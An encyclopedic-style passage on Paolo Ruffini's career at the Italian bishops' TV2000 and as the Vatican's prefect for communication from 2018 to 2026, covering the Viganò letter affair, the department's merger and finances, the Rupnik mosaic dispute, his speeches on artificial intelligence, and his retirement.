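Italy's Catholic bishops' conference owns TV2000, the InBlu radio network, the daily newspaper *Avvenire* and the news agency SIR. The television channel and the radio network both date from the late 1990s. Pope Francis told their staff that belonging to the bishops was not a limitation but an expression of great freedom (Holy See Press Office, *Udienza ai Dirigenti e ai Dipendenti di TV2000 e Radio inBlu2000*, 2024). Ruffini started at TV2000 on 5 May 2014 and also ran InBlu.

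Ruffini's predecessor at TV2000, Dino Boffo, had edited *Avvenire* for fifteen years and had criticised Berlusconi in its pages. In 2009 the Berlusconi family's *Il Giornale* published documents about Boffo's alleged conviction for harassment. Boffo resigned from *Avvenire* that September, and *Il Giornale*'s editor, Vittorio Feltri, later retracted the account. Italian journalists have since used the phrase "Boffo method" for a smear campaign against a critic, according to *Blitz Quotidiano*. Boffo became director of TV2000 in October 2010, and the channel's publishing company, Rete Blu, dismissed him in February 2014. Two weeks later his lawyers said he would contest the dismissal, which they called sudden, unjust and without stated grounds, *Blitz Quotidiano* reported. Ruffini had said much the same about his own removal from Rai 3. There is no sign that Ruffini had any part in what happened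 to Boffo.

The channel appointed a new head of news at the same time, Lucio Brunelli, who had covered the Vatican for Rai 2's news bulletin. In the 2024 speech Francis recalled that the staff had begun to rethink and reorganise their work ten years earlier, the year Ruffini and Brunelli arrived, but he did not mention either man.

By mid-2015 TV2000's audience had grown 16.2% in a year, but from a very small base. Blitz Quotidiano remarked that most Italians did not know where to find the channel on their remote controls. Its great success was the rosary, which it showed live from the French shrine of Lourdes at 6 p.m. with two fixed cameras. The prayers averaged a 4.12% audience share, often more than double what La7 was getting at that hour with old detective series. *Sulla strada* ("On the Road"), in which a priest, Dino Pirri, discussed the Gospel, reached 2.15%. Coverage of Francis's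 visit to Turin on 21 June reached 5.29%. Such peaks probably owed more to the pope and to Catholic devotion than to any new idea of Ruffini's.

In spring 2017 TV2000's audience was 12.3% larger than a year before. MIA Market, the website of a trade fair in Rome, gave the figure as a "12,3 share", which cannot be right for a channel of this size. In the early morning, when it broadcast Mass, the channel had a share of 2.31%, up 40%, and ranked seventh among the national channels. The early-afternoon audience rose by 41%, thanks to the news and to *Topacio*, a Venezuelan soap opera that doubled the previous year's ratings with a share of 0.72%. Some later programmes reached about 1%, including a daily programme on Francis's activities and a travel series with the well-known presenter Licia Colò. Despite this growth, the channel's audience remained tiny outside religious programmes. Even La7's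 poor average share for 2014 was more than four times that of *Topacio*.

Ruffini's channel also made programmes that took more work than fixed-camera broadcasts. In October 2017 it presented *Il lavoro che vogliamo* ("The Work We Want"), a documentary about unemployment, at the Rome film festival. A month later it covered Francis's seven-day trip to Myanmar and Bangladesh with the Vatican's television centre. Ruffini was thus already dealing regularly with one of the offices he would soon run.

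### Padre nostro

TV2000's best-known programme under Ruffini was *Padre nostro* ("Our Father"), a series of nine episodes shown on Wednesdays at 9 p.m. from October 2017. In each one, Francis discussed part of the Lord's Prayer with Marco Pozza, a young priest and prison chaplain in Padua. Pozza also spoke with other guests during the series.

Newspapers abroad picked up the pope's remarks, and TV2000's press office collected the coverage, from *The Times* of London to *Clarín* in Buenos Aires. *The Times* highlighted his admission that he sometimes fell asleep while praying. In December Francis prompted a more serious discussion by criticising the line "lead us not into temptation", which he called a bad translation because a father does not push his child into temptation. The Italian bishops had already used a different wording in their 2008 Bible, and they brought it into the Mass in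 2020, so the programme publicised the change but did not cause it. It was remarkable for a channel with an audience share of around 1% to get a pope to speak at length about a prayer and to have *The New York Times* report it.

### Viganò's resignation

The Vatican post became vacant because of a letter. In June 2015 Francis had created a Secretariat for Communication to bring the Vatican's separate media under one management, and had put Dario Edoardo Viganò in charge of it. Viganò was a priest, an expert on film and a former head of the Vatican's television centre. (He is not Carlo Maria Viganò, the archbishop who called on Francis to resign later in 2018.)

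The most detailed account of Viganò's resignation is Winfield's *Vatican press chief resigns over doctored letter* (2018), an Associated Press report. In March 2018 Viganò presented eleven short books on Francis's theology that the Vatican's publishing house had produced for the fifth anniversary of the pope's election. He read out parts of a letter from the retired pope, Benedict XVI. Benedict praised Francis's philosophical and theological training and wrote of an inner continuity between their papacies. The letter was useful to Viganò because conservative critics accused Francis of breaking with Benedict's teaching.

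But Benedict had also declined to write about the books. Viganò's office sent the press a photograph of the letter after blurring the lines where the refusal began. When the Associated Press reported this, unnamed Vatican sources denied that anyone had hidden or manipulated anything. They said the photograph was "clearly artistic" and that Viganò had read the blurred part aloud at the launch, according to ANSA's *No manipulation of Benedict letter* (2018). That did not explain the omission of another paragraph, which became public only when the secretariat published the full letter on 17 March. In it, Benedict expressed surprise that the series included Peter Hünermann, a German theologian who he said had virulently attacked papal teaching.

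The secretariat said it had omitted the remarks about contributors out of discretion, not to censor Benedict, according to Vatican News' *Full text of Pope emeritus Benedict's letter released* (2018). Discretion could plausibly explain not reading a private criticism of a named theologian in public, but it does not explain the altered photograph or the impression that Benedict had read and endorsed the books. The timing was also embarrassing, since Francis had recently devoted his annual message on the media to "fake news".

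Viganò offered his resignation on 19 March so that his presence would not delay or damage the reform, and Francis reluctantly accepted it two days later. The pope kept him in the department in the new post of assessor, usually the third-ranking position in a Vatican office. Lucio Ruiz, the department's secretary, ran it in the meantime. Apart from the letter, Viganò also had difficulty with many longtime employees, who disliked his management style and some of his decisions, such as giving up the Vatican Radio name.

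### The appointment of 5 July 2018

On 5 July the Vatican announced that Francis had chosen Ruffini, then 61. The official notice listed his degree and jobs, but neither it nor Vatican News gave a reason for the choice. Any explanation has to rely on the circumstances and on what observers wrote.

Francis had first thought of someone else for the post. In an interview with Reuters published on 20 June, he said he had at one point offered it to a woman, who turned it down because of other commitments, according to National Catholic Register's *Pope Says No to Women Priests, Yes to Women in Curial Leadership*. Whispers in the Loggia's *A Lay "Cardinal"* (2018), a post on a blog that closely follows Vatican appointments, mentioned reports that Francis had also been trying out Ruiz for the role.

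According to the same post, Ruffini had the advantage over Viganò of having both managed organisations and made programmes. He was also better at personal relationships, which mattered in a department that was merging newsrooms with long histories and strong loyalties. The post cited a report that some of his staff at TV2000 wept at the news. However, he was said to speak no English and had little experience of international media, which were drawbacks in an office with more than 600 employees from 40 countries. McElwee reported in *Francis picks journalist as new communications czar* that Italian journalists largely welcomed the choice of a professional. Francis knew TV2000's work, having met its staff in 2014 and recorded a series for it. This probably helped Ruffini, though neither Francis nor the Vatican gave it as a reason for the appointment.

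### The first lay prefect

News reports called Ruffini the first layperson to head a Vatican department. This is true if "department" means one of the main offices of the Roman Curia and "head" means its prefect. Laypeople had run smaller offices before him. John Paul II appointed a layman to run the Vatican press office in 1984, and Francis appointed another, the American journalist Greg Burke, in 2016, so Pulse Nigeria was wrong to call Ruffini the Vatican's "first-ever lay communications officer". A few laypeople and nuns had also held the third-ranking posts in larger departments.

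The same report stated that cardinals or bishops had previously filled the position, but its only previous holder, Viganò, was a priest. Newspapers called him "monsignor", an honorary title that popes also give to ordinary priests. The mistake may come from the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, an older office led by archbishops, whose duties the new department absorbed. O'Connell (2018), the Vatican correspondent of the Jesuit magazine *America*, correctly dated Viganò's appointment to the creation of the secretariat in 2015.

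The description was broadly right for the Curia as a whole. *Pastor Bonus*, John Paul II's 1988 constitution on the Curia, gave the title of prefect to the heads of the nine congregations, then the Curia's most powerful departments, and to the heads of its highest court and the papal household. Whispers in the Loggia noted that all of them except the head of the household were cardinals by virtue of their office. Francis had later given the title to the heads of his new secretariats, and in appointing Viganò he had already given it to someone below the rank of bishop.

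Ordination was required because of jurisdiction, the power to make binding decisions in the government of the Church. Under canon law, ordained men can hold this power and laypeople can cooperate in its exercise, so *Pastor Bonus* reserved business that needed it to the ordained. The department for the clergy makes decisions that bind priests, while a department that runs a radio station and a newspaper has much less need of jurisdiction. Francis drew this distinction in the June interview, saying that he had no problem with a woman heading a dicastery without jurisdiction and giving the Secretariat for the Economy as an example.

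On 23 June 2018, less than two weeks before the appointment, the Vatican announced that the Secretariat for Communication had become a dicastery. The Associated Press treated this as a downgrade, "presumably so a layman could head it", and McElwee suggested something similar. That explanation is doubtful, because Francis had spoken of the offer he made to a woman before the new name was announced, and the department he named as suitable for a woman to lead was a secretariat. The change may have made the appointment easier to accept inside the Curia, but Francis evidently did not think he needed it to appoint a layperson.

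*Praedicate Evangelium* ("Preach the Gospel"), the constitution with which Francis replaced *Pastor Bonus* in June 2022, allows any baptised Catholic to head most Vatican departments, Reuters reported. This depends on each department's particular competence and power of governance, so not every post is automatically open. The constitution also ended the distinction between congregations and lesser councils by making nearly all of them dicasteries, the supposedly inferior name that the communications department had received four years earlier.

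When the Vatican presented the constitution, the Jesuit canon lawyer Gianfranco Ghirlanda argued that a department head's authority comes from the mission the pope gives him, not from ordination. On that view, a layperson could also run a department with jurisdiction. Other canon lawyers and some cardinals disagreed, because they read the older law as tying the power of governance to holy orders. Ruffini's appointment had not depended on this question, since Francis made it under the old constitution, for a department whose main work was publishing and broadcasting.

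## Prefect for Communication, 2018 to 2026

### The department

When Ruffini took over the department in July 2018, it was three years into a merger of nine organisations, some of them very old. The Vatican has had a printing press since 1587, a newspaper since 1861 and a radio station since 1931. Dulle (2026), in *The changing face of Vatican communications*, called the department a "Frankenstein". De Carolis, in *The humble ambition to communicate to all*, interviewed Ruffini about it in March 2021 for Vatican News, the department's own news website. The department first absorbed the old council for social communications, the press office, part of the internet service, Vatican Radio, the television centre and the publishing house. It completed the merger in 2020 by adding the newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, its photographic service and the printing plant.

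Most of these bodies had previously managed their own money. Their income came from sales and from subsidies paid by the Secretariat of State, the office that works most closely with the pope, or by the administration of Vatican City.

The prefect runs the department, including its budget, staff and plans, but the pope appoints his most important subordinates: the department's secretary, its editorial director, the head of the press office and the editor of the newspaper. The Secretariat of State gives the department instructions on official announcements. Within those limits, the department makes many choices that Catholics around the world notice. The Catholic Herald's *EWTN's president Alvarado appointed to head Vatican communications* mentioned the broadcasts of papal events, the selection of pictures and decisions about what information is worth sharing.

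Ruffini told De Carolis that the department had 565 employees, down from 640 at the start of the reform. More than half of the original staff (332 people) had worked for Vatican Radio. Annual personnel costs fell from €33.9 million in 2014 to €29.5 million in 2020. This 13% drop is close to the 12% drop in staff, so nearly all of the saving came from having fewer employees. The annual deficit was about €6.9 million lower in 2019 than in 2014. Ruffini put the total saving for 2015 to 2019 at €16.6 million.

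These figures come from the department itself and show how much the deficit fell, but not how large it was. They also cover more of Viganò's time in charge than Ruffini's. By a provisional estimate, the deficit in 2020 was €7.2 million below its 2014 level and about €0.3 million lower than in 2019. The pandemic makes 2020 a poor year for judging management, but most of the improvement came before then.

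The department produced a lot for its size. In 2020 Vatican Radio broadcast 12,000 hours of programmes in 41 languages. The news website published in 43 languages and recorded 250 million page views, the television centre made 337 live broadcasts, and the publishing house brought out 165 books. A foundation that raised money for the department from private donors paid for new equipment, including a shared control room for radio and television.

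Ruffini said that people had often misunderstood the reform, and that it was meant to keep each organisation's history alive and adapt material to each platform instead of blending everything together. He wanted lay employees, priests and members of religious orders to see their own work as a necessary part of the whole. He also wanted closer links with local churches, so the department offered dioceses and parishes a tool for showing Vatican material on their own websites. Its next projects included making its material accessible to people who cannot see or hear, and setting up a system for accrediting journalists remotely.

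Money remained a problem. In October 2024 Francis told the staff that they had to save more and look for other funds, because the Holy See could not go on supporting them as it had. He said he knew this was bad news, but that it was also good news because it would stir everyone's creativity (Holy See Press Office, 2024). InfoVaticana's *El Dicasterio para la Comunicación despide a Ruffini tras ocho años* (2026) reported that the Vatican's media were working in 58 languages by the time Ruffini left. Covering more languages while finding savings was an achievement, though the number of languages does not show how much the department publishes in each one or how many people read it.

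### New editors and the press office resignations

On 18 December 2018, five months after Ruffini arrived, Francis filled two of the main posts below him. Andrea Tornielli, the Vatican correspondent of the Turin daily *La Stampa*, became editorial director, responsible for coordinating the different media. Andrea Monda, a writer and teacher of religion, became editor of *L'Osservatore Romano*, replacing Giovanni Maria Vian, a historian who had edited it since 2007.

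Francis formally made both appointments. He had known Tornielli for years and had given him a book-length interview, so he did not need Ruffini to suggest him. Ruffini may have had more influence on the choice of Monda, who had appeared in a TV2000 series about his school lessons. A pope would normally consult the prefect about such posts, but there is no public account of what Ruffini advised.

On 31 December the director of the press office, Greg Burke, and his deputy, Paloma García Ovejero, announced their resignations, effective the next day. Burke wrote on Twitter that, at a time of transition in Vatican communications, it was best for the pope to be completely free to assemble a new team. Ruffini called their decision a free and autonomous choice and said he respected it. Francis made Alessandro Gisotti, a longtime Vatican Radio journalist, interim director, and in July 2019 gave the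 post permanently to Matteo Bruni, who already worked in the press office.

The resignations came thirteen days after Tornielli's appointment, and Burke mentioned the transition, so it is reasonable to think that the reorganisation had something to do with them. But neither official publicly blamed Ruffini, and the evidence does not show that he pushed them out. In 2019 Ruffini gave the press office a multilingual team, drawn from the department's existing staff, to deal with journalists from different parts of the world.

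### The Rupnik dispute

The most damaging controversy of Ruffini's eight years was over a website's pictures of art by Marko Rupnik, a Slovenian priest whose mosaics decorate about 200 churches and chapels, including one in the Vatican. More than 20 women, mostly former nuns, have accused Rupnik of sexual and psychological abuse, according to Reuters' *Vatican denies decision made in abuse trial against artist priest Rupnik* (2026).

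In December 2022 the Jesuits, Rupnik's religious order, disclosed that they had suspended him. They said the Vatican's doctrine office had dismissed the claims because they were too old to prosecute under Church law. In June 2023, The Dialog reported, the order said it had expelled him for disobedience after compiling a 150-page dossier of accusations it found credible. Francis waived the time limit that October, allowing a Church trial. Vatican News meanwhile kept using photographs of Rupnik's mosaics to illustrate articles about saints and feast days.

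Ruffini defended this on 21 June 2024 in Atlanta, at the annual conference of Catholic journalists in North America, when members of the audience asked him about the mosaics after his address. *'I think you're wrong'* (Dulle, 2024) reports that Ruffini said the department would publish no new photographs of Rupnik's art but had no plans to remove the existing ones.

His main argument was that the Vatican's investigation was still open. OSV News' *Vatican communications prefect on using Rupnik art* (2024) quoted him as saying that Christians "are asked not to judge" and that it would be wrong to anticipate a decision. He also said that the department had not decided what was not its responsibility to decide, but choosing pictures was plainly its responsibility. The open investigation is a good argument against punishing Rupnik before a verdict, but a much weaker reason to illustrate a feast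 day with his work, because replacing a picture does not convict anyone and there are centuries of other Christian art to choose from.

Waiting for a verdict was also hard on the accusers. Arocho Esteves (2026) wrote in *A long-awaited reckoning* that the allegations had met with cover-ups and bureaucratic delays for more than three decades.

Ruffini also made a religious argument. LaRosa (2024), in *Vatican communications prefect*, reported that he called removing the art "not the Christian response" and said that throwing stones was not a way to heal anyone. He asked the journalists whether taking a photograph off the website would bring him closer to the victims. When some said yes, he told them they were wrong. But the women who objected were asking the Vatican to stop showing the mosaics on its website, and he could have agreed to that without condemning the man who made them.

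*Head of Vatican communications strongly defends continued use of Rupnik art* (Altieri, 2024) opens with Ruffini's least defensible remark: "We're not talking about abuse of minors." The remark was accurate but irrelevant to whether the pictures hurt the women who had accused Rupnik. Ruffini was speaking English, which he reportedly did not speak at all when Francis appointed him. That may explain some of the clumsy wording, but not the policy of using Rupnik's art, which the department had followed for a year and a half.

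The *National Catholic Register* editorial *What Is the Vatican Trying to Say About Father Rupnik's Art?* (2024) said that the department's use of the art and Ruffini's defence of it seemed "shockingly tone-deaf". The newspaper belongs to EWTN, an American Catholic broadcaster that had sponsored the lunch where Ruffini spoke and had often criticised Francis's papacy. Cardinal Seán O'Malley, head of the pope's commission for the protection of minors, raised the same objection inside the Vatican on 26 June, in a letter to the heads of all its departments. According to *Pope's safeguarding czar urges Vatican to take down Rupnik artwork*, he warned against displaying art in a way that could imply exoneration or "a subtle defense" of alleged abusers.

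O'Malley's commission advises the pope and cannot give orders to other departments. On the day the commission published O'Malley's appeal, several of the women who accused Rupnik also asked Church institutions to remove his work. *Rupniks remain on Vatican site despite O'Malley appeal* (2024) reported that Vatican News nevertheless kept on its site a mosaic of Saint Irenaeus by a studio linked to Rupnik.

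Almost a year later, under a new pope, Vatican News took down the pictures of mosaics that it had often used for feast days. They were gone by Monday 9 June 2025, four days after Leo XIV met the commission, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican News Removes Rupnik Art From Website*. Condon (2025), in *Under the surface*, noted that the department neither acknowledged nor explained the removal. Readers had just complained again because one of the pictures illustrated that Monday's feast. The Catholic Register (2025) reported that many survivors considered the change long overdue.

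It is unclear who made the decision. Ruffini was still prefect, so his department must have carried it out, and the timing suggests that the meeting with Leo or the commission had some influence. Ruffini had said the Vatican should wait for a verdict, but it removed the pictures before there was one. Thirteen months later, in July 2026, the Vatican denied a blog's report that Church judges had acquitted Rupnik, and ABC News' *Vatican defends secrecy in sensitive abuse case involving ex-Jesuit artist Marko Rupnik* (2026) reported that the trial was still going on.

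### Statements on artificial intelligence

Six days after the Atlanta conference, Ruffini opened a meeting in the Vatican on communication and artificial intelligence (AI). Raviart and Merlo reported in *The algorithm at the service of humankind* that he said AI translates everything into calculation, and asked whether everything can be reduced to a statistical probability. He also asked how to protect people who work in the media, and how to make the large platforms work with one another so that they do not treat people as a store of data to exploit.

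Some of these questions came from Francis, whose message for that year's World Communications Day had also asked how to protect media workers and make platforms compatible. The question about calculation seems to be more Ruffini's own. It is less useful than the others, since a weather forecast is also a statistical probability and people can still check whether it was right. Employers and lawmakers can act on his questions about jobs and data. Paolo Benanti, a priest and professor of ethics who spoke after him, went further and called for regulation, which he compared to traffic laws.

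In August 2024 Ruffini sent a recorded message to more than 300 Catholic communicators at a convention in the Philippines. According to *Dr. Ruffini*, by April, Lagarde and Saludes, he told them that the basic question was about people, not machines, and that technology would never replace freedom, love or the surprise of meeting someone. He asked whether AI would strengthen communities or make lonely people lonelier, and whether it would increase equality or create new hierarchies based on control of information. Francis had raised the same fear of a new class system in his message. Ruffini said that rules, ethics, philosophy and theology were all necessary, but he proposed no particular rule. He was more optimistic in this message than in most of his speeches on the subject, and told his audience that the digital world was still changing and that they could shape it.

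He was gloomier a year later, in a message to African Catholic journalists meeting in Accra, Ghana, which his colleague Janvier Yameogo read out for him (Catholic Trends, 2025). He warned of a crossroads between the "dictatorship of the machine, driven by totalitarian thinking" and human freedom (Aquilino, *Ruffini*). The contrast is too simple, because most decisions about AI concern who controls a system and what they use it for. Ruffini partly recognised this in the same message. He called the informal ties that technology makes possible a resource for the Church, and asked for regulation centred on the human person, a point he credited to Leo.

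That October, at a conference in Rome on the future of news, he argued that without facts there can be no truth, without truth no trust, and without all three no journalism or democracy. *Ruffini* (2025) quoted the passage, which closely resembles a well-known saying by the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

His last major event on AI as prefect was a conference his department organised at a Roman university on 21 May 2026. De Carvalho (2026) reports in *Analyzing AI's impact on media, communities and inequalities* that he told the conference the greatest danger was to accept passively that knowledge no longer belongs to us, and to let systems we have built think for us.

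The speakers he brought together disagreed about AI. Kashmir Hill, a reporter for *The New York Times*, described people who had lost touch with reality through relationships with chatbots. Vineet Khosla, the chief technology officer of *The Washington Post*, explained how his company was building AI tools to help its reporters and said the company wanted to reach readers who already ask AI for news.

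The conference took its title, "Preserving Human Voices and Faces", from Leo's message for that year's World Communications Day. Leo received the participants the next day and gave an address, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"* (2026). A few days later he issued *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholics treat these papal texts as teaching, an authority Ruffini's speeches don't have. He mostly used his speeches to bring papal concerns to journalists and to add some of his own about news and truth.

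### Confirmation, retirement and successor

When a pope dies, nearly all heads of Vatican departments lose their posts. Ruffini therefore ceased to be prefect when Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo confirmed him on 9 May, the day after Leo's election, as Catholic-Hierarchy's *Mister Paolo Ruffini* records. Leo provisionally kept all the department heads while he considered his own appointments, so the confirmation was not a particular sign of favour.

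On 2 June 2026 Leo named María Montserrat Alvarado the next prefect, starting on 1 November. She was born in Mexico City and spent 14 years at the Becket Fund, a religious-freedom organisation in Washington. Since 2023 she had been president of EWTN News, which produces news in seven languages, according to Vatican News' *Nombran a María Montserrat Alvarado como Prefecta del Dicasterio para la Comunicación* (2026). OSV News' *Montse Alvarado prepares to step into Vatican communications prefect role Nov. 1* (2026) reported that, at 39, she would be the youngest prefect in the Curia and the first woman who is not a religious sister to lead a dicastery.

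Ruffini's departure looks like an ordinary retirement. He was 69 when Leo announced the change and turned 70 on 4 October, four weeks before he left. He had five months to prepare the handover and promised to work with Alvarado on it. Alvarado was running EWTN's news division when its newspaper published the editorial against Ruffini, but there is little evidence that her appointment was a rebuke to him.

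The Catholic Herald was harsher, writing that Vatican communications desperately needed a new approach, which Ruffini had "consistently proved incapable of delivering", and citing the Rupnik dispute. It also expected Alvarado to turn the department more towards the English-speaking world. The Rupnik dispute supports a serious criticism of Ruffini's judgement, but it is little evidence of how he managed the merger. The department's figures on the merger, though incomplete, are better than the word "incapable" suggests.

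The staff said goodbye to Ruffini on 30 October at Palazzo Pio, the department's headquarters near St Peter's, with applause, a toast and a blessing from the priests who work there. InfoVaticana reported that he recalled the difficulties of the previous eight years and summed up those years in five words: transition, dedication, journey, joy and beauty. He linked the words to the 2015 document with which Francis had created the department. Alvarado thanked him for his commitment and faith. His term ended the next day. Catholic-Hierarchy now lists him as prefect emeritus and gives no later post.
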